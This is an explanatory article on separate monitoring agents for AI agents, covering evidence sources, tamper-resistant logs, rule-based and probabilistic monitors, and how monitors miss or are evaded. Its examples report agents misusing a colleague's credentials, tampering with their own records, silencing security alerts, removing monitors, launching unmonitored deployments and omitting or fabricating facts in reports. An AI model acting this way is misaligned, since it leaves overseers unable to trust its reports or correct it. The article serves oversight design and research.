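# Independent monitoring agents for deployed AI agents and their direct reporting lines

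## What a separate monitoring agent is

A monitoring agent is a computer process, often an AI model, that watches other AI agents and reports what it finds to people with the authority to stop them. An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, an email account or a shell (a text window for giving a computer commands). Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to judge, an agent changes files and sends messages, and its steps often take effect before anyone has looked at them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that tools that take such actions, by changing files, running programs or moving money, rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

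Monitoring can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering either an automatic safeguard or a human review, according to *Technical primer* (2026), a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute adds that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### One action and its consequences

In a hypothetical case, a software company's test system, a set of programs that checks every change engineers make to the product, breaks one evening. An engineer asks a coding agent to repair it by morning and goes home. Her request starts an *instance* of the model, which is one running copy with this task and its own history. Three hundred other instances may be working in the company that night, each on a different task.

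The instance works in a loop. The model writes out its reasoning (its *chain of thought*) and then a request to use a tool (a *tool call*). The surrounding program carries out the call and returns the result, and the model reasons about that and makes the next call. The messages, reasoning and tool calls together make up the *transcript*. After some forty steps, the agent has found that the test system cannot reach a database because its password has expired. The agent should ask the database's owner for a new one, but it has also come across another engineer's password in a file in a shared folder. It reasons, roughly, that this password would work and that the task is to get the tests running. It then calls the shell and logs in to the database under the other engineer's name, and the tests pass.

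OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes AI auditors that the company uses to probe its models for misbehaviour. Among other things, the auditors found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks.

That one login leaves two records. The program that ran the command adds it to the transcript. The database server, which is not part of the agent's program, logs the account, the machine and the time. Records like the server's, made by the surrounding systems rather than the agent, are called *telemetry*. A *monitor*, which runs separately and can read both records, compares the latest part of the transcript with the task. Here, a request to repair some tests has led to a login under the account of someone who had nothing to do with the request. The monitor finds the matching line in the server's log and sends an alert with both records attached.

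The alert travels over a *direct reporting channel*, a path that the monitored agent cannot read, edit, delay or switch off. A human responder, a member of the security staff on call that night, reads the evidence, pauses the instance, cancels the exposed password and telephones its owner, who says he had not allowed this. A search then finds the same behaviour in eleven other instances that week, so the responder takes the matter to the *highest safety tier*, the person or body with final authority to halt a deployment, who does not answer to the team running the agent. That tier decides whether the company should stop using the model until the fault is fixed.

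A real alert followed a similar path in September 2026, during training rather than everyday use. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a model in a live training run reached the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened containment.

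### The three properties

A monitoring agent is separate if it runs as its own process, has its own evidence, and sends reports that the monitored agent does not handle.

A monitor needs to be separate from the agent because anything that stops or alters the agent's program also stops or alters a monitor built into it. A second instance of the same model counts as separate if it runs elsewhere on its own instructions. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), while Anthropic uses models weaker than the ones they monitor, according to *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (Diario TI, 2026). Whether a model can fairly judge closely related models affects how good the monitor is, but not whether it is separate.

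A monitoring agent needs separate evidence because the agent it watches may tamper with its own records. In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Roughly one in five of the agents involved had tried to tamper with the records of their own activity, according to The Indian Express. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told the paper that a watcher which depends on records the watched agent can edit has "a real weak point, not a hypothetical one". In the invented case, the transcript alone would have been enough to raise the alarm because the agent left it intact. If the agent had altered the transcript, the server's log would still have made it possible to raise the alarm.

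OpenAI has disclosed that an agent disabled security alerts because it took a user's instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to cover monitoring notifications too. By OpenAI's account, the agent misread the instruction and was not planning to hide anything. But the people waiting for alerts would miss them either way, so the third property makes no assumption about the agent's motives.

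### How it differs from other checks

The simplest check is to ask the agent what it did. In the morning the engineer finds a message saying that the test system works again and the database connection is restored. This is true, but it leaves out the borrowed password. The model that judged the password acceptable to use also judged whether to mention it, so one mistake spoils both the work and the report. Some self-reports are worse than incomplete. OpenAI's auditors also found instances of models fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

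A company can also build a filter into the agent's own program, such as a list of commands that the program refuses to run. A filter is fast and cheap, and it would have stopped the login if anyone had thought to forbid it. Some people conclude from this that companies should limit what agents can do instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen answer that monitoring exists for the failures that companies cannot predict and so cannot write limits for.

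This seems right but slightly overstated, because a monitor also needs some notion of what a failure looks like. Arora himself points out in The Indian Express that a monitoring system can be no better than the boundary it checks against. A monitor built on a language model is better only in degree. It can check a command against the task that led to it, whereas a list of forbidden commands catches only what is on the list. In practice developers use both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* puts monitoring alongside sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment), blocking safeguards and training the model itself.

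Testing before release differs from monitoring because it examines the model and not the work. OpenAI concedes that no developer can put a model into every situation it might meet, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one might expect. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so tests can still be used to rank models. But the company cannot learn from them that a particular instance has logged in under a colleague's name on a particular night.

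Monitoring agents during real work has weaknesses that testing lacks. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors may miss them. OpenAI notes that when a safeguard blocks an action, no one can learn what the agent would have done without the safeguard.

The last method, and the oldest, is to have a person read every step. This may well be the best method for one agent on one short task. Davenport, a business technology writer who has argued for keeping a human in the loop, writes in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that it can work only for a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". He contrasts this with the about 10,000 agents that OpenAI put to work on a single problem in September 2026.

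### Why developers want it now

Agents' tasks are now too long, and the agents too numerous, for people to read all their work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's own estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI sells these agents, and the hours measure how long a person would need, not how long the agent ran. Even so, the figures describe long stretches of work in which nobody steps in.

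The investigation of a single incident, the Hugging Face break-in, shows how much there can be to read. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had about 1,300 transcripts to go through, many of them millions of tokens long. A token, the unit of text a model processes, averages about three quarters of a word, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need about fifty hours for a transcript of one million tokens. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than thirty working years. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's small team gave most of the reading to AI and spent roughly $400,000 on it. OpenAI's wider review of recent agent activity involves 50 petabytes of records, which cost the company more than $500,000 a day to go through, The Indian Express reports.

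*Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023) proposed a monitor for tests of AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, on the open internet. Before AutoGPT took any action on the web or in the file system, a second model received the proposed step, the task and the agent's previous output, and scored the step for safety from 0 to 100. A score below a set threshold stopped the test, and the system ranked and logged suspect steps for people to examine.

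In the trial by Naihin and colleagues, the monitor caught 98.3% of the bad steps, and about 18% of its flags were false. These numbers matter little today because the monitor ran on GPT-3.5, which has since been superseded, and the researchers wrote the 57 bad steps by hand after finding no unsafe ones in a sample of 100 real outputs. The design also did not guarantee that the monitor would be separate from the agent. It assumed that the agent might run directly on a user's computer with complete control over it, including any monitoring software on the same machine.

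Three years later, this is ordinary practice at the largest developers. AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors all models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, in every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where they have tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the four-layer monitoring system.

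### An ideal with working parts

No developer has published a system that matches the invented case at every point. Diario TI reports that Anthropic's monitoring of internal use reviews transcripts after the event and examines only a 0.2% sample of part of the traffic. It also reports that OpenAI's alerts outside frontier training reach human responders only in working hours. According to NDTV Profit, when outside customers use OpenAI's most capable models, flagged cases do not routinely go to the company's human reviewers. The system can pause the conversation where automatic intervention is supported and show the user what it found, and a business customer can arrange for alerts to go to its own security team. If the company with the broken test system were such a customer, a human responder would be alerted only if the company had arranged for its own security team to receive alerts.

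Some of these shortfalls are due to cost, and not all of them are faults. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a bank that logged every reasoning step and tool call of its agents would face impractical storage and processing costs. They recommend heavy monitoring for high-stakes work, such as checking loan applications, and light monitoring for other work, such as summarising meeting notes. Whether low *coverage*, the share of agent activity that a monitor examines, is alarming therefore depends on what the unexamined activity is.

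A system can be close to the ideal in one part and far from it in another, so the parts are best judged separately, in the order they came up in the borrowed-password example. The monitor must be able to see the relevant records, and the monitored agent must not be able to reach either the records or the monitor. The monitor must be able to tell from those records when something is wrong. Its report must bypass the monitored agent, much as human organisations have long let people report past a superior, and reach someone who can act on it, up to the safety committees at the top. How far anyone should rely on the monitor depends on its *detection rate*, the share of real problems in the examined activity that it flags, and its *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless activity that it flags.

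Monitoring arrangements also differ in how people use the findings. Under *asynchronous monitoring*, the review runs alongside or after the agent's actions without delaying them, so the login succeeds and the alert follows. Under *blocking monitoring*, the review must approve an action before it takes effect, so a rejected login never happens. A developer can also use the findings to train the agent, which may teach it to stop misbehaving or merely to hide its misbehavior. Someone must also decide who may read the monitor's records, which include everything the engineer asked the agent to do.

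## What the monitor can see and how it is kept out of the agent's reach

Computer security has had a standard for this kind of monitor since 1972, when James Anderson described the *reference monitor* for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them might write programs to reach files they had no right to see. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Every attempt must pass through it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

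GCOS III, a large operating system of the period, failed all of these requirements. Most of it ran with the memory checks suspended, testers had broken into it several times, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to analyse in full.

An AI model can meet the first requirement if engineers connect it so that each of the agent's tool calls has to wait for its approval. Every attempt then passes through the model. Many monitoring agents only report, so whether they meet the requirement depends on how much of the agent's activity they cover. A monitor designed to read only a small sample of transcripts does not meet it.

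The second requirement is harder to meet. Engineers can put the monitor on a machine that the agent cannot reach, but the monitor still has to read text from the agent, or from a stranger's web page that the agent visited, and text can sway a model's judgement. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors built on language models as susceptible to *prompt injection*, or instructions hidden in material that a model reads.

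A monitor built on a large language model cannot yet meet the third requirement, because nobody can analyse such a model completely. Its verdicts are also unstable. Sistla and colleagues tested Auto Mode, a setting of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a model reviews commands before they run, and found that it could give different verdicts on the same record from one run to the next.

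Tether, a system from Google DeepMind, comes much closer to Anderson's ideal. It judges an agent's actions by 24 written rules, and its developers used a proof-checking language to prove, for example, that data marked secret never reaches the agent under those rules. But the proof covers only the rules, so people can verify only a small part of the system. Tether also relies on the operating system, on the software that records what each command does, and on a translation of those records into the terms used in the rules. When the developers had an AI model attack an early version, 40% of its attempts succeeded because of gaps in the recording. Two rounds of repairs brought that figure to zero. A reasonable design would have small, fixed programs collect the evidence and enforce the limits, and use the AI model only to judge what the evidence means.

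### Watching from inside and from outside

A monitor that is hard to tamper with often has a limited view of what it monitors. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes this conflict for intrusion detection systems, which are programs that look for signs of a break-in. A detection program on the monitored computer can examine that computer's files, logs and running programs, but an intruder who takes over the computer can keep the program from detecting the break-in or make it send false reports. A detection program elsewhere on the network is much safer, but it can examine only network traffic.

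Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed *virtual machine introspection*, which runs the watched computer as a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer inside a real one, and puts the detection program outside the simulation. The thin layer of software that runs the simulation, now usually called a hypervisor, keeps the two apart. It also lets the detection program read the virtual machine's memory, processor and disks, and it can intercept some operations as they happen. This protection depends on the hypervisor being hard to break, and Garfinkel and Rosenblum point out that two existing hypervisors, Disco and Denali, had only about 30,000 lines of code each, far fewer than a full operating system.

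From outside the watched machine, the detection program can read memory only as pages of bytes. It needs details of how the operating system arranges its data to work out which programs are running, and an intruder who changes that arrangement can mislead it. Garfinkel and Rosenblum accept this, and treat everything that comes from the watched machine as "tainted", meaning possibly false or even harmful to the program that reads it. Their design still prevents an intruder who distorts this data from switching off the detection program.

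The same conflict arises with agents. Monitoring software inside the agent's program can read the agent's task and reasoning, but it stops when the program stops. Monitoring software at the operating system or network level keeps running, but it can read only file names and addresses, not why the agent used them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this distance between an agent's intent and its low-level actions a *semantic gap*.

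Agents are easier to monitor than the computers of 2003 in one way. The language model usually runs on its own server, separate from the machine where its commands take effect, and the agent's tools do not normally reach that server. A developer who records the transcript there gets an inside view of the agent from outside the machine it acts on, without reconstructing that view from raw memory.

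### Five places to watch from

The transcript is the most informative record. IT Brief UK reports that in OpenAI's standard internal coding deployments, the monitor receives the whole conversation, including the chain of thought, the tool calls and their outputs. In March 2026, less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside this monitoring, mostly in custom-built or local set-ups. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring the chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

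A transcript contains only what went into a tool and what came back. If the agent runs a script that changes ten files and prints "done", the transcript may show only the command and "done". Anyone who can write to where the transcript is stored can also alter it, including the agent if its own program saves the transcript on a machine where the agent has a shell.

A *tool-call gateway* is a separate service that receives the tool name and request details of each call before it takes effect, and can refuse the call. In an example from Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an agent that knows its user's account number opens an email containing a hidden instruction to send the number to a stranger. The gateway withdraws the sending tool as soon as the agent opens the email, so the instruction has no effect. Dongol proves that if a gateway withdraws every tool an injected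 instruction could use when the agent first encounters untrusted content, and never restores those tools, the injection can leak nothing that the task itself would not have revealed. The proof assumes that each injected instruction leads to a single call.

This protection stops an agent from replying to the email even when its task requires a reply. The result also applies only to agents that follow a plan fixed before they read anything untrusted, so it doesn't cover a coding agent that chooses each step as it goes.

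How much a gateway reveals depends on the tools. A request to send a given text to a given address shows almost everything the action will do, but a request to run a shell command may show almost nothing, because one command can start a program that reads files and opens network connections. In the tests by Sistla and colleagues, Auto Mode failed to detect harmful actions inside scripts because the command line did not show what the scripts would do. An agent cannot alter a gateway that runs on another machine, and it cannot bypass the gateway if only the gateway has the passwords for the tools. The gateway's administrators could still alter or bypass it.

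Operating-system events show what a script did, whatever the command that ran it looked like. To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program normally has to make a *system call*, which is a request to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A record of system calls therefore includes the script's actions.

A monitor cannot tell an agent's purpose from system calls alone. An agent that puts a harmful change into a file it may edit makes the same system calls as an agent that puts in a good one. In two collections of recorded agent work, Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the records in one and 22.1% in the other could not be judged without understanding the content. System calls can also make harmless work look bad. A command that searches a whole disk for a word opens every file on it, including secret ones, and Tether then has to treat them all as read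 by the agent. This caused 17 of its 74 false alarms. Anyone with administrator rights on the machine that makes the records can also interfere with the recording.

Network logs are easier to protect, since a company can make them on a separate machine, but they contain little detail without further equipment. Network system calls give only a numerical address, whereas a *proxy*, a server that passes on all requests to the outside, can record the full web address and the contents. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy must be able to decrypt it, and Tether's proxy could do so only for simulated websites. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices, which include sending any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

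A security team with a complete network log may still be unable to tell which agent produced the traffic, especially if the agent existed for a single job or ran several layers deep in another process. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, a software company's security chief gives the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The log also omits anything the agent does without using the network.

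Lastly, a monitor can watch the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to its next word. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI uses small classifiers on them, called activation probes, as a first screening step. Probes can detect a pattern that the model never puts into words, but activations contain no direct record of what happened to a file or a server. The agent cannot edit its activations with its ordinary tools. Only whoever runs the model can record them, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot use this method.

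### One upload, five records

Sistla and colleagues use an example to show why one record is rarely enough. An agent is allowed to read a company's inventory for checks on the company's own machine and to upload status reports to an outside website, but it must not send the inventory outside. The agent uploads a harmless report. It then overwrites the report with the inventory and uploads the file again with exactly the same command. If the coding agent that repaired the tests did this, each vantage point would have a different record of the second upload.

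| Vantage point | What it records of the second upload | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The user's request, the agent's reasoning, the copy command, the upload command and the website's reply | Whether the commands had any effects that did not appear in their output |
| Tool-call gateway | The upload command, the time and the account that sent it | What is now in the file, unless the gateway connects the upload with the earlier copying |
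| Operating-system events | A program read the report and connected to a numerical address; earlier, another program read the inventory and wrote to the report | Why the agent did this |
| Network log | The numerical address and the time; with a proxy that can decrypt, also the web address and the inventory itself | Which file the data came from, and perhaps which agent sent it |
| Model activations | Possibly a pattern that a probe associates with misconduct | Which file went where, and whether the upload succeeded |

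The two upload commands are identical, so a check that examines each command alone must allow both or block both. Tether distinguishes them by labeling files. The inventory is initially labeled "sensitive" and the report "public". When the agent copies the inventory over the report, the report also becomes sensitive, and the upload rule then blocks it. Any further copies of the data would also be labeled sensitive.

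Tether runs a command on a disposable layer over the real file system and holds back its network requests, to find out what the command does before it can do harm. It records the system calls, applies the rules, and then commits or discards the changes. On the records within its scope, Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs and wrongly stopped 4.7% of the harmless ones. On the same runs, Auto Mode with its default settings stopped 91.6% of the harmful ones and 9.7% of the harmless ones.

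The comparison is biased in Tether's favor because its developers left out runs that Tether could not fully trace, such as those with background programs or database queries, and had refined its rules on records from the same collections. Still, the reason Auto Mode missed some of the scripts would apply to any monitor that has only the text of a command.

A company that only wants to watch the agent, without delaying its commands, can join the records afterwards. AgentSight does this with eBPF, a Linux kernel feature that lets small, checked programs run inside the kernel. One such program captures the agent's exchanges with its language model while they are unencrypted. Another records the system calls of the agent and of every program it starts. AgentSight then matches the two streams in three ways: by which program started which, by timing (an action within 100 to 500 milliseconds of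 a reply from the model), and by content, such as a file name that appears in both. A second language model checks the joined record for anything suspicious.

In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. A system-call log alone would have shown a program reading a file and using the network, which a normal build also does. This was a single demonstration, and they report no detection rate.

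### Keeping the agent away from the monitor

These records lose value if the agent can change them or the process that reads them. The most basic protection is to give the monitor a separate account. Operating systems and online services assign permissions by account, so if the monitor uses the agent's account, the agent has all the monitor's rights. The monitor also needs its own passwords and keys, and permission to read the agent's records, but it has little need to change anything in the agent's workspace. This is ordinary security practice. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on agents. *Federal cybersecurity officials urge safeguards for agentic AI deployment* lists identity management, isolation and limited privileges among the guidance's recommendations.

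A separate account on the same machine protects the monitor only while the agent lacks administrator rights. Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries that AgentSight watches as tamper-proof, but this overstates the protection, since AgentSight runs on the same machine as the agent. Garfinkel and Rosenblum had already pointed out that detection programs inside the kernel are vulnerable in this way, because on many systems a privileged user can alter the kernel. A monitor on its own machine avoids this problem, provided that the agent cannot get into that machine either. That cannot be taken for granted, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters during the July 2026 incident, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

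The monitor can also fail without anyone attacking it. If it crashes and the agent carries on, the agent works unwatched until somebody notices. Security engineers call this *failing open*. In Garfinkel and Rosenblum's design, the hypervisor can suspend the watched machine until the detection program has restarted, which they counted as an advantage. A company can do the same with an agent by pausing the instance whenever its monitor stops responding. This is easy for a coding job that isn't due until morning, but harder for an agent in the middle of serving a customer.

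Records need protection for longer than processes do, because an investigator may want them months later. An *append-only* log accepts new entries and offers no command for changing or deleting old ones. Engineers can add a check that reveals any change made by other means. It uses a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and calculates the fingerprint of each entry from the entry itself together with the fingerprint before it:

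*new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint, new entry)*

A toy calculation shows how the chain works. Suppose the rule is to multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. The previous fingerprint is 412, and the new entry records a login by account 57. Then 412 × 31 + 57 = 12,829, so the new fingerprint is 829. The next entry contains the number 20, and 829 × 31 + 20 = 25,719, so the next fingerprint is 719. If someone later changes the login from account 57 to account 58, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 830 instead of 829, and then 750 instead of 719. The change shows up in every later fingerprint they check.

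Real hash functions produce far longer fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same one. Even so, a chain of this kind only makes a log tamper-evident. It does not stop anyone from changing an entry, and someone who can rewrite the entire log can recalculate all the later fingerprints. The usual remedy is to send the latest fingerprint to another machine every few minutes. A chain also cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written.

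The monitor's settings, which are easy to overlook, determine which work it examines, how often, and who receives its alerts. Coding agents are a special problem because they edit software, and the switch that turns monitoring on is often part of that software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that, in October 2026, the agent that silenced OpenAI's security alerts was doing routine coding, as was a second agent, which removed a monitor while copying existing code. A company can keep the monitor's settings where the agent's account has no write access, and require a person from another team to approve changes. The path that alerts take needs the same protection.

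### Sub-agents and later jobs

An agent can start other agents, as well as programs that keep running after it has finished, and any of these may need monitoring. OpenAI has seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). OpenAI now plans to require a *safety case* for every category of workload, which is a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate. It also plans to terminate automatically any workload that falls short.

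This seems to be the right approach, because it takes the decision away from whoever starts the job. If the platform attaches a monitor to each job and refuses to run the job without it, neither engineers nor agents have to remember to turn one on. Separating the monitor from the agents doesn't help on a job where the monitor isn't running. Monitoring every job is also Anderson's first requirement applied to a new setting, and the one that large developers have found hardest to meet. Diario TI reports that the Hugging Face break-in began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running.

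Attaching a monitor to each job doesn't by itself show which agent was responsible for the job. AgentSight can follow the programs that an agent starts directly, and its developers used it to watch six coding agents working on one project. But it loses the connection if an agent tells the operating system's scheduler to run a program an hour later, because the scheduler isn't one of the agent's programs and the delay far exceeds the half second within which AgentSight links events.

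*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by labelling programs and files instead of matching times. It also uses eBPF, and assigns a number to each request to the language model. The program that made the request carries the number, and so does any program it starts. When a labelled program writes a file, AgentLoupe records the number for that file, and any program that later opens the file takes on the number. This links the scheduled job to the request behind it, even if the agent stopped running long ago. Each request gets its own number because otherwise almost everything on the machine would eventually carry the same label.

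These systems cause a modest delay. Both groups timed Claude Code on similar kinds of work with and without monitoring, and Bao and colleagues measured AgentSight again on their own machine.

| Task | AgentSight, as measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, as measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and summarising a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
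| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight adds an average of 2.9% to the time an agent's task takes in both sets of measurements, and AgentLoupe adds about 6.7%. The individual figures are less certain than the averages, since each rests on only three or five runs and an agent does not take the same steps every time. In one comparison, a reduced version of AgentLoupe appeared to speed the work up by 0.1%. The percentages do not include the bill for the second language model that reads the records, which may well be the larger cost for a company with thousands of agents.

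The accuracy of AgentLoupe's labels is a more serious concern than their overhead. Bao and colleagues demonstrated the system on two invented attacks, and in both it traced the later action to the request that had caused it. They have not yet measured how often it links unrelated events or misses a real link. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in the kernel of a single machine, so tracing a job that an agent starts on another machine requires a monitor there too and a way to connect the two records.

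## How the monitor decides that something is wrong

A log entry alone does not show whether an action was acceptable. When the coding agent used another engineer's password, the database server recorded an ordinary successful login. To judge such records, engineers can write rules in advance, estimate from earlier runs how likely the current run is to end badly, or have a language model assess the transcript. OpenAI's current system relies mostly on language models, but the two older methods make it easier to see what any monitor needs to judge correctly.

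### Rules about the order of events

*Runtime verification* means checking a program against a written specification while the program runs. Computer scientists developed it for conventional software, and *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) applies it to AI agents. The paper's example is an agent that deals with faults in a computer system. The agent collects diagnostic data, saves a copy of the system's state, makes a repair and sends a report to someone outside.

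A rule for such an agent might be "no destructive repair without a fresh approval". Before a machine can check this, someone has to decide what the words mean. Suppose that a destructive repair is any command that overwrites data, and that an approval is fresh if a person gave it no more than three events ago. Engineers can then write the rule in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about the order of events:

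*G (repair → O≤3 approval)*

*G* means "at every point in the run", the arrow means "if the first, then the second", and *O≤3* means "at least once within the last three events". So whenever the agent requests a repair, a person must have approved it within the last three events.

A monitor for this rule needs to store only one number, the count of events since the last approval. An approval sets the count to zero, and every other event adds one. A repair request breaks the rule if the count is above three or if nobody has approved anything yet.

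| Event | Events since the last approval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads the error logs | No approval yet | No violation |
| 2. The database's owner approves a repair | 0 | No violation |
| 3. The agent saves a backup | 1 | No violation |
| 4. The agent requests a repair | 2 | No violation |
| 5. The agent runs the tests | 3 | No violation |
| 6. The agent reads the error logs again | 4 | No violation |
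| 7. The agent requests another repair | 5 | Violation |
| 8. The owner approves another repair | 0 | No violation |
| 9. The agent requests the repair again | 1 | No violation |

The repair commands at events 4 and 7 may be identical, like the two uploads in the inventory example, but the rule distinguishes them by the events that came before each one.

This works only if the monitor receives the right events. Suppose an engineer stops sending it log reads and test runs because they seem like clutter. The request at event 7 now comes three events after the approval instead of five, so it passes. Ferrando warns that discarding diagnostic events can make an approval look more recent than it was, so changing the filter also changes the rule.

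He also proves that an exact monitor for a rule exists only if any two histories that look the same to the monitor require the same verdict. If the approval record doesn't include the task, for instance, a monitor with only that record can't tell an approval for one task from an approval for another. A cautious monitor could reject every doubtful request, but it would also reject some good ones. The approval also has to come from a record that the agent didn't write, since an agent's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval.

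Event 9 causes a different problem. If the monitor checks whether the agent has *ever* requested an unapproved repair, the answer stays "yes" after event 7, and a company that blocks work whenever the agent has broken a rule would also block the approved repair at event 9. Ferrando solves this by having one check decide whether the current request is permissible, while the audit log keeps the earlier attempt. The seemingly simpler alternative, clearing the monitor's memory after each rejection, could also erase approvals or the record that someone had withdrawn one.

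Some rules require an agent to do something. If a rule requires only that the agent eventually delete its copy of some customer data, the agent can never violate it while running, because it may still delete the copy. Engineers therefore add a deadline. The monitor starts a countdown when the agent makes the copy, cancels it when the agent deletes the copy, and reports a violation if the time runs out. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses such countdowns for traffic laws. For example, once the light is green and the road ahead is clear, a self-driving car has 100 time steps, or 10 seconds, to start moving.

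Rules always produce the same result for the same record, and a person can see afterwards why an alarm went off. They are the best choice where a company knows exactly what must not happen. But like lists of forbidden commands, they catch only failures that somebody anticipated.

### Estimating where a run is heading

A countdown rule raises the alarm only when time runs out. Wang and colleagues' ProbGuard system is meant to warn earlier by estimating the chance that a run will end in a violation.

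In the main example, a household robot making dinner turns on the stove and then goes to the front porch to fetch a package. The safety rule is that the robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. For nine minutes the robot breaks no rule, although the danger keeps growing.

People who know the setting first choose a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for too long. A set of answers is a *state*, so three questions give at most eight states. ProbGuard then uses records of earlier runs to count how often each state followed each of the others. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state in 31 of them, a probability of about 17%.

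With only a few recorded runs, some possible changes of state will not have happened yet, and a plain count would give them a probability of zero. ProbGuard can avoid this by adding one to the count for every change that is physically possible:

*P(next state t, given state s) = (times t followed s + 1) / (times s occurred + number of possible next states)*

The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. The risk of ever reaching the unsafe state is then an average over the possible next steps:

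*risk(s) = sum over all next states t of P(t, given s) × risk(t)*

The unsafe state has a risk of 1, and any state from which the robot cannot reach it has a risk of 0. ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe, which is 1 − risk, falls below a chosen threshold.

Some invented numbers show how the calculation works. Suppose that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on has an 80% chance of finishing and turning the stove off, and a 20% chance of leaving the room. Once outside, it has a 50% chance of coming back, a 20% chance of switching the stove off remotely and a 30% chance of staying away too long. Then:

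*risk(kitchen) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × risk(outside)*

*risk(outside) = 0.5 × risk(kitchen) + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1*

Solving the two equations gives a risk of about 7% in the kitchen and 33% outside, so the probability of staying safe drops from 93% to 67% when the robot walks out. With a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard would intervene at that moment, several minutes before the robot broke the rule, but with a threshold of 50% it would intervene too late.

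Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with a robot run by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. They learned a separate Markov chain for each task from 30 runs. In most tests, ProbGuard ended the run when the probability of staying safe fell below the threshold. In one test, it instead added a warning to the agent's instructions and let the agent continue.

| What ProbGuard did | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
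|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Ended the run | 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Ended the run | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Ended the run | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Ended the run | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warned the agent | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

ProbGuard's strictest setting cut unsafe runs by more than nine tenths, but mostly by stopping nearly everything. Only about 13% of the runs ended in either a completed task or a violation. Keeping 13% of the runs at random would have left about 5% of the total unsafe and about 8% complete, and ProbGuard did better than that. The warning preserved much more useful work, but it went to the agent and not to a person, so it helped only as far as the agent followed the advice.

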